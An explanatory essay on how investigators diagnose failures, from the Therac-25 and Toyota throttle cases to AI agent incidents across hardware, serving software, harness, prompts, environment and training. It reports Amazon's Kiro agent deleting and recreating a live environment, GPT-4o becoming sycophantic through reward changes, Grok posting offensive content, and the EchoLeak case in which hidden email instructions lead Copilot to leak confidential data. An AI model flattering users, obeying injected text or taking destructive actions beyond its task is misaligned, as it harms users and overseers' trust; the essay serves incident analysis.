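The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023 because the software rejected a correct measurement. The lander measured its altitude with a laser rangefinder and also calculated it from its own motion. The two values agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, SpaceNews reports. The ground then dropped by about three kilometres, and the measured altitude jumped.

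This produced a large difference between the measurement and the software's estimate. A filter treated the difference as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the software later estimated an altitude of zero when the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander kept descending at less than one metre per second until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the surface.

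Nobody could retrieve the rangefinder to test it, but the jump in its readings matched a cliff of about the same height on the lander's route. The jump accounts for only about three of the five kilometres. The rest may have come from drift in the software's estimate, which the rangefinder was no longer correcting.

ispace attributed the failure to software that did not perform as expected. Yet the filter did what its designers wanted. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, said they had chosen it "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The fault was in the assumption that so large a jump could only mean a broken sensor.

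That assumption was safer when the designers made it. ispace originally planned to land on a flat plain called Lacus Somniorum, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. The company moved the site to Atlas crater after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. The warehouse robot's turning rule also became dangerous when its surroundings changed.

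ispace's filter works like the plausibility check suggested earlier for the warehouse robot. But the ground beneath a moving spacecraft really can drop by kilometres at a crater rim, so the designers needed a limit based on the actual route. They could also have let the software accept the rangefinder again after a long run of steady readings, though the A330's rules for accepting data after a spike show that such a provision needs careful testing too.

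### Waymo and stopped school buses

The software changes after the Tempe crash came with a simulation of that crash. After Waymo changed the software in its driverless taxis, they continued to pass stopped school buses on public roads.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out on 22 September 2025. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings between the start of the school year and Waymo's recall that December, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles, School Bus Fleet reports. Waymo told NHTSA it had finished installing the update on 17 November.

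The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB later added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation.

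On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

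These facts show that the update did not eliminate the behaviour, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose NHTSA's count covered three months of school before the update and six and a half months after it. If the update had changed nothing and Waymo's cars had met buses equally often throughout, about 68% of the incidents would have happened after it. If the update had halved the rate, the share would still have been 52%. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period. Waymo's point about citations is also weak evidence, because police do not cite every violation and few school buses run in summer.

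The violations may have continued because the update only partly corrected the right fault, or because it corrected one fault and left another that produces the same behaviour. The law is clear about what a driver must do, so the missing requirement, if there is one, is probably a detailed rule about when a stopped car may move again. NHTSA says the car in the Atlanta case "failed to remain stopped", which fits this possibility. But one case is not enough to confirm it, and the car might have stopped for some other reason.

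The NTSB has not yet determined a cause either. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators could replay the sensor data from a violation that occurred after the update. If the software failed to detect the flashing lights and the stop arm, the fault is probably in the learned components that recognise objects. If it detected both and drove on, they should examine the rules for when a car may proceed, and check whether the code follows them.

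## Why are first diagnoses often wrong or disputed?

Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a repair. In the 1980s, the maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, blamed an overdose on a switch, redesigned the switch and announced that the machine was far safer. The machine then gave four more patients massive overdoses. Later, two teams of experts studied the throttle software in Toyota cars that had accelerated without the driver's intent, and they reached different conclusions.

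### The Therac-25 and the microswitch

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine fires an electron beam at a target, using about 100 times the current it uses for electron treatment. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the high-current beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives far too much radiation.

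No official body investigated the six known Therac-25 overdoses, which happened between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed them in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985. The machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators usually did, and kept doing so until the machine would no longer continue. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

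AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. Its engineers suspected that one of the three microswitches that report the turntable's position had failed briefly. When they wired that error into a machine, they found that one wrong signal could leave the computer with an ambiguous position, but this did not show that a switch had failed in Hamilton. They changed the design to tolerate a failed switch and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yet AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause", and its tests of the microswitch were "inconclusive".

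AECL's claim that it had improved the machine then made the next overdose harder to recognise. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. Hospital staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They did not suspect an overdose, because AECL had told them the machine was now much safer. AECL also wrote that no malfunction could have caused the burn and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton and a patient in Georgia had already sued.

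### Eight seconds at the keyboard

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The actual dose was so large that it had overwhelmed the detectors. She pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

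AECL's engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing the message, then suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and the machine burned another patient on the face.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the sequence with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the overdose occurred only if she edited the entry quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to produce the message at will. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it the next day until Hager explained that speed mattered.

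The cause was a race condition, a software fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at once. Leveson and Turner's account allows the sequence to be followed step by step:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode and moved to the bottom of the screen, which the software treated as the end of data entry.
2. One task began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. It checked for edits only during the first part of that time.
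3. The operator changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
4. A second task used the new entry to position the turntable for electrons, while the first kept the beam settings for X-rays.
5. No code compared the two, so the machine fired the stronger beam without the X-ray equipment in its path.

AECL told hospitals to disable the cursor key and began to correct the software. But on 17 January 1987, before AECL had installed the corrections, a man in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He died in April from complications of the overdose.

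A different software fault caused this accident. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable unless the counter was zero. The counter was stored in one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at that moment, while the turntable was in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient.

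If each press was randomly timed, about one in 256 would have coincided with a zero. An engineer who repeated the procedure 100 times would have had a 68% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would have needed about 765 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. AECL checked the hardware for a week before it examined the software and found the mistake. Leveson and Turner think a software fault probably caused the Hamilton overdose too, and an FDA official suspected this same fault, but nobody can now establish which fault it was.

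### The interlocks AECL left out

The older Therac-20 also had the race condition, but it harmed nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started using it. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain corrections triggered the same bug, but independent circuits stopped the beam from coming on.

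These circuits were interlocks, which prevent a machine from operating unless a condition is met. In the Therac-25, AECL had replaced many of them with software checks. The race condition and the counter were software faults, but giving software almost sole responsibility for safety was a specification fault. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of one in 100 billion that the computer would select the wrong energy.

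After the Hamilton accident, a consultant and Canadian regulators asked for an independent device to check the turntable's position. AECL did not add one until after the second Yakima accident, which such a device would probably have prevented regardless of how the counter behaved. The final repairs also included a circuit to cut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, engineers could not gain much confidence in two other functions by inspecting the complex code, so AECL added interlocks for those too.

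Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents result from mistakes in the requirements, and they consider the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. FDA reviewers complained that AECL had little documentation of its software specifications, which made it hard to compare the code with what it was supposed to do.

### What NASA looked for in Toyota's throttle

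The dispute over Toyota's cars began with complaints that they had surged forward, sometimes while the driver was braking. In newer models, sensors, a computer and a motor had replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota had already recalled cars because the pedal could stick or get trapped by a floor mat. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could also cause the surging.

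NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) focused on the 2005 Camry. NASA engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of the throttle software and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. They exposed the cars to electromagnetic interference well above the levels used for certification. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none accelerated. The engineers also found no car that would naturally repeat a large, unintended throttle opening.

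NASA did find a damaged pedal in a complainant's car. A tin whisker, a fine crystal that can grow from tin plating, had connected the signals from the two pedal sensors. This made the car accelerate jerkily, but releasing the pedal still closed the throttle. A runaway would have required a second, specific fault, and NASA found no sign of such a pair of faults in the six cars or in warranty records.

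NASA's other hypothetical cause was a software malfunction that opened the throttle, kept the engine running properly and left no fault code. Its engineers found no path through the code that would do this. They analysed the longest times software tasks could take, but treated faults related to timing margins as outside the study's scope. On the Therac-25, timing determined whether a patient received a normal treatment or an overdose.

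Another reason NASA doubted an electronic cause was that complaints did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but did rise after publicity. This is good evidence that the new throttles did not cause most of the complaints, but weaker evidence against a rare fault, which would be hard to see among complaints with other causes.

NASA concluded that Toyota's electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings, but added that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". Automotive Fleet quotes a stronger claim from the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NHTSA's investigations could not support so broad a statement because, according to the National Academies, the agency did not design them to "prove out" a vehicle system.

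Testing could not support it either. NASA estimated that drivers reported about one unintended acceleration per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system testing. Even if every driver report had described a real electronic fault, that much testing would have had only a 2.5% chance of encountering one. If drivers had reported only one event in ten, the chance would have been about 22%.

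### What Barr told the jury

In October 2013, the software expert Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma jury trial over a crash that killed Barbara Schwarz. In an account that Benjaminson (2014) reposted, Barr writes that his team found what NASA had looked for, a malfunction of the main processor that could open the throttle and that no fail-safe reliably detected.

The Camry's software consisted of 24 tasks that were all supposed to keep running. Barr argued that one flipped bit in the operating system's memory could stop a task, much as radiation might corrupt an aircraft's computer. NASA had noted that the software kept several copies of important throttle values, but even accurate copies do not help if the task that uses them has stopped. In one example from Barr's evidence, a car with cruise control set to 68 miles per hour accelerated past 90 after a task stopped,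 and no fail-safe intervened for about 30 seconds.

Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy that followed the trial, reports that Barr thought the crash was more likely than not caused by the death of "Task X", which controlled the throttle and cruise control among other things. Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, criticised the design more generally. He testified that it had more than 10,000 global variables (values that any part of a program can change) and that this alone made it unsafe. The jury found against Toyota.

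### "Possible" and "happened"

NASA and Barr disagreed about whether the software contained a defect that could open the throttle. Barr's evidence on this question is stronger, because he demonstrated a defect and NASA only failed to find one. But his demonstration shows only that the defect could cause a crash, not that it caused a particular one.

The physical evidence from the Oklahoma crash was about 150 feet of skid marks, which, according to Koopman (2014), implied that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. That counts against the explanation that she had simply pressed the accelerator by mistake. But a stuck pedal or a floor mat could also hold a throttle open, so the marks alone cannot identify software as the cause. A recording of the software's state before the crash could have done so, but NASA found that Toyota's cars had no way to capture that state before an event.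 If Task X stopped, restarting the car could have erased the only trace of it.

The court also required less certainty than an accident investigator might. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, so a cause with a 60% probability could satisfy a jury but fall short of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's threshold for "probable". The verdict concerned only one crash, so it did not establish how many of the 3,054 complaints about Toyota vehicles that NASA counted were due to software. NASA's doubts about the complaints in general also did not settle what happened in Oklahoma.

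### Where inquiries stop

Every cause has earlier causes, so investigators need a stopping rule for when to stop asking why. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stopping point arbitrary and argue that it lets investigators' assumptions influence which causes they emphasise. They cite the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's principle of "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". AECL's engineers looked for a hardware fault in Hamilton, found a weakness in the switches, and stopped there because they had a part they could redesign.

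Software faults are particularly easy to mistake for hardware faults. Leveson and Turner note that if a machine keeps no record of its internal state, engineers can always attribute a software error to a momentary hardware failure. For example, a turntable might be in the wrong position because of a faulty switch, a wrong command or a motor that briefly malfunctioned, and any of these faults can disappear before an engineer arrives.

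The practicality of a repair can also affect the diagnosis. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) examines how factors other than an accident's causes influence the remedies investigators recommend. If a switch is cheap to replace and a control program would take a year to rewrite, an engineer has a reason to settle for evidence that the switch was at fault.

Manufacturers can also limit what others can check. AECL refused to give hospitals its source code, and its quality assurance manager could not name the two outside experts who he said had reviewed it. In the Toyota case, Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Barr's 800-page report was also not public. A company may correct its own diagnosis, as the AI developer Anthropic did in 2026,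 but outsiders who lack the evidence to challenge a diagnosis cannot rely on the company to correct it.

### The nearest human

An inquiry can also end too early by blaming a person. Dekker (2017) contrasts investigators who conclude with "human error" with those who start there and ask how people's tools and working conditions contributed. In Tyler, an inquiry could have blamed the operator for typing the wrong letter and then ignoring a warning, without examining the conditions she worked in. The machine accepted her correction on screen, the message did not mention an overdose, and such interruptions were routine. She also could not tell that the patient was in pain, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

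In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes people who take the blame for automated systems over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to EPIC's summary. This can happen by accident or by intention. The dispute over whether the operator was the probable cause of Uber's crash in Tempe raises the same concern.

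The term describes a risk and does not show that a particular operator was blameless. NASA noted that drivers sometimes press the wrong pedal, though it could not estimate how often. Investigators therefore need the same kind of evidence to blame a driver as to blame a sensor. If they blame the driver only because they found nothing wrong with the car, they are assuming that a fault they could not reproduce did not exist.

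### Asking why the controls were inadequate

Leveson's alternative is to begin with the controls that should have prevented the accident. *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* introduced her model, now known as STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she intended to go beyond assigning blame. It treats safety as the enforcement of constraints, such as "the strong beam must not come on unless the X-ray equipment is in place". Software, operators, companies and regulators all help to enforce them, but each acts on information about the system that may be wrong or arrive too late.

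CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) is the matching investigation method. Investigators identify the hazard and the constraint that failed, map who or what was supposed to enforce that constraint, and ask why each control was inadequate. Part of a CAST analysis of the Tyler overdoses might look like this.

| Who or what had control | What was needed | Why the control was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
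| Software | Matching beam and turntable settings | Two tasks could use different entries, and no code compared them |
| Operator | A halt after the first overdose | The display showed a low dose, and her training suggested that overdoses were virtually impossible |
| AECL | Discovery and correction of hazards | Its safety analysis left out programming errors, and it did not follow up early reports properly |
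| FDA | Early warning to hospitals | The law did not require hospitals to report accidents |

The table still includes the race condition, but it also includes three problems that would remain after a programmer fixed it. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us (2019)* lists STAMP and CAST among four widely used methods that examine accidents in this way. Investigators who use these methods still need a rule for when to stop. They could add the hospital, the legislature or AECL's competitors to the table, and someone who looks for inadequate controls after an accident will nearly always find some.

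Engineers, regulators and courts still need to know which defect they are dealing with. A programmer cannot correct a race condition described only as "inadequate control". When AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to disable the cursor key, the FDA rejected the letter because it did not describe the defect or the danger, and ordered the company to notify the hospitals again. The Oklahoma plaintiffs had to persuade a jury that a defect in the car had caused the crash.

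However, engineers can sometimes protect a system before anyone has diagnosed the fault, as happened on the A330. The Therac-25's single-pulse circuit guarded against software faults that nobody had yet found. NASA observed that a brake that overrides the throttle gives a car similar protection against unintended acceleration, whether the cause is electronics, software or a trapped pedal. Such a device needs to be independent of the part it guards against. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

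## Which parts of an AI agent can be at fault?

AECL blamed a switch for an overdose that a software fault had probably caused. Investigators can make a similar mistake with an AI agent by blaming the language model, which is only one part of the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

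A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The serving software, which runs the model, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Another program, the harness, assembles the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the results of earlier actions. If the model writes a command, the harness carries it out.

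Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on an office server but keep the 2024 invoices, and the agent deletes the invoices. The fault could lie in any of six layers.

| Layer | What may have happened | Typical symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and arithmetic | A processor miscalculated, so the model named the wrong folder | Rare errors that follow one machine | Repeat the calculation on another machine |
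| Serving software | It picked a token the model considered unlikely | Worse answers for some requests or on some platforms | Run the same model on another platform or with older serving software |
| Harness | It dropped the sentence about the invoices | Trouble in one product, while the model works normally elsewhere | Read the exact text the model received |
| Instructions | The system prompt called for deleting all files over a year old | A shift in behaviour soon after a change of wording | Remove lines one at a time and rerun |
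| Environment | Someone had put the invoices in a folder named "temp" | Trouble that follows a particular file, web page or permission | Change that item and rerun |
| Training | Training rewarded the model for freeing as much space as possible | A habit that persists across servers, products and prompts | Compare model versions and check what the reward favoured |

The exact text the model received is usually the best place to start. If the sentence about the invoices is missing, investigators can look for the fault in the harness before they test the model.

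### Chips that miscalculate

A processor can give a wrong answer without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2022) reports that these errors leave no trace in system logs. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips like the one suspected in the A320 incident. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 that sometimes miscalculate.

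During training, such an error may produce a value that is not a number. Every calculation that uses the value then fails, so the problem spreads across the cluster and can halt it. A wrong but plausible value is harder to notice, and Meta warns that training can then appear to progress for weeks or months while the errors build up.

Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* recommends restoring a copy of the model saved before the anomaly and running the same steps again. If the anomaly returns on different machines, the data or the code is the more likely cause. If it disappears, the more likely cause is a defective chip. To find the chip, Meta repeats short training runs on smaller and smaller groups of machines. Halving the group each time would isolate one bad machine among 1,024 in ten rounds, but only if the error keeps recurring, which errors from defective chips may not do.

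*TrainSDC* (2026) describes a tool that repeats some of the model's calculations during training and requests a replay of the step if something looks wrong. When researchers deliberately corrupted values in two small models, the tool raised an alarm for 71% of the faults in one and 63% in the other. It missed more than half of the smallest faults, which altered only ten values. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without a fault.

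Chips can also miscalculate while a trained model is answering. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) deliberately flipped bits in three models working on 13 kinds of task. The models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt or producing the first token, on which all later tokens build. As one remedy, Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. Such experiments show what a faulty chip could do to an answer, but not how often that happens to real users.

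A hardware error during training can also alter the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that intermittent faults could cause lasting changes to the weights. Every copy of the model would contain these changes, so moving it to healthy chips would not help, and the hardware fault would look like a training fault.

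### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the serving software and denies that Anthropic had reduced quality to cope with demand.

The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It misrouted only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed requests among its servers. Two days later the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users could get repeated bad answers while others noticed no problem.

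On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips introduced the second bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Before the serving software picks a token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones. Anthropic used an approximate method for this because it was faster, and expected errors only among the least likely candidates. The compiler bug sometimes made the method discard the most likely token. After "The capital of France is", for example, the software might have dropped "Paris" and chosen from the remaining tokens.

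An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. Parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. In the 16-bit format, for instance, probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4010 both become about 0.4004. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 to deal with dropped tokens. Its engineers removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the fault in the approximate method.

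Replaying a prompt was unreliable because the same prompt could work or fail depending on which operations ran before it or whether a debugging tool was on. Anthropic could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It later switched to an exact method for choosing tokens.

Anthropic's own evaluations did not show the decline that users reported. The company explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to detect in an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly, and its accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on misrouted questions. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the score falls by 0.16 points, and if 16% are, it falls by 3.2 points. Chance alone typically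 moves such a score by about 1.8 points.

In hindsight, the differences between platforms suggest that the model's weights were not at fault, because a fault in the weights would have appeared wherever the model ran. The second and third bugs did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and on Google's cloud service fewer than one Sonnet 4 request in 250,000 went to a wrong server. At the time, however, the overlapping bugs produced contradictory reports, and nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with the routine change made that day. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

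### A forgetful harness

In March 2026 Anthropic began investigating new complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. It confirmed that the models still worked normally for customers who called them directly, so the fault had to be in the software or instructions around them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the models did before answering, because long waits made the program seem frozen. This was a specification fault, because the setting worked as designed but users preferred better answers to faster ones. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

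The second change, on 26 March, contained a software fault. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Its first tests found no harm. Engineers then used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a counterfactual test called an ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

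The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and InfoQ (2026) adds that staff and the public were using different versions of the program. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later gave the faulty code changes and the surrounding code to two of its models, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

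Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit. Even so, the session files let her measure a change in behaviour from outside the company, though they could not show which line of code caused it.

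### Grok's instructions

Editing an agent's instructions can change its behaviour within hours, even if the model stays the same. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

A second case followed in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI explained that a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Its engineers ran ablations and identified three passages. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human. xAI switched Grok off on X after about 16 hours, deleted the instructions,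 and reran the posts that had triggered the bad replies to check the fix.

The case involves both software and specification, because a faulty update inserted obsolete text that then acted as a bad specification. xAI also stated that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, but its ablations support only the narrower conclusion that this model misbehaved with those lines and not without them. Another model might have stayed civil when given the same lines. xAI could have tested this by giving the old instructions to several models and comparing the replies.

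Czopek (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, thought Grok's training had probably contributed. She also pointed to an instruction xAI published over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. If that instruction had been enough by itself, the trouble should have begun before the 7 July update, so the timing favours xAI's explanation. The two sets of instructions could still have reinforced each other.

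### The environment and the Kiro dispute

An agent's environment includes the files and web pages it reads, the tools it uses and the permissions it holds. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of two faults in a newer model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme and gave an offensive answer. Removing that page from the search results would have prevented the answer, so the environment was at least partly responsible. When users asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. No web page had prompted that search, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the official instructions did not require it either, which suggests that the tendency came from training. xAI adjusted the prompt and said it was also working on a fix to the model.

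A dispute over Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, centred on permissions. In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that engineers had let the agent act without human intervention.

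Amazon called the cause "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption was brief and affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times also counted a second outage, but Amazon says that one did not affect AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

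Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion whatever had prompted it, so the access settings were a cause. But they do not explain why the agent, Kiro, deleted a working environment. Investigators could repeatedly give Kiro the same task and permissions in a copy of the system. If it deleted the environment in most runs, the agent or its instructions would also be at fault. If it did so once in a thousand runs, the deletion would more likely be a rare bad choice, though still a dangerous one with those permissions. Investigators could also ask experienced engineers to solve the same problem, to test Amazon's comparison with manual work. Neither account includes the agent's logs, so outsiders cannot tell which description fits.

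Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which guards against mistakes by people as well as by the agent. Similarly, Anthropic believes that a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its models would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Such a finding shows what could have prevented the incidents, but not what was wrong with the model.

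### Habits from training

During one stage of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called a reward, acts as a specification because the model learns whatever earns a high score, including behavior the developers did not want.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger or impulsive plans. In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

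Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The finished model also did well in standard evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because users in the trial liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, since people tend to give good ratings to a model that flatters them.

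OpenAI first edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery and then restored the previous model. Restoring it showed that the update was responsible, but not which part of the update, because all the changes were reversed together. To identify the part, OpenAI would have had to train further versions, each without one of the changes.

A later case gives better evidence about a single reward. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how engineers first grouped ChatGPT's answers by the personality the user had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per answer as the rest. For the same training problems, the engineers then compared answers that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. The reward for the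 Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suspects that some of the rewarded answers became training examples, which made the model more likely to use the words again. It withdrew the personality in March 2026. Its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the habit and published a command that removes the instruction. As with Grok 4, changing the prompt can hide a fault that remains in the weights.

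### Matching factors to records

The developers in these cases each chose their own method and decided what to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a common framework, partly modelled on how aviation investigators classify human error. It divides causes into three groups and lists the records investigators need in order to check each one.

| Group | Examples | Records |
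|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, rewards, system prompt, harness | System prompts, harness logs, design documents, change logs |
| Contextual factors | Unclear task, faulty tool, malicious web page | User's request, outside text the agent read, tool versions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Overlooked message, misread request, poor choice, badly executed command | The model's written reasoning, its answers and actions |

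Cognitive errors come after system and contextual factors in the chain of causes, closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive error" for a visible flaw in what the agent did, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. They divide these errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The office agent failed at observation if it never opened the message about the invoices, and at understanding if it read the message but took "2024 invoices" to mean invoices paid in 2024. Investigators might be able to tell which failure occurred from the agent's written reasoning, though this does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

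They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the harness's failure to filter it was a system factor. But the public information was not enough to determine whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a request from the user, or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to settle that, and the change logs to judge Microsoft's repair.

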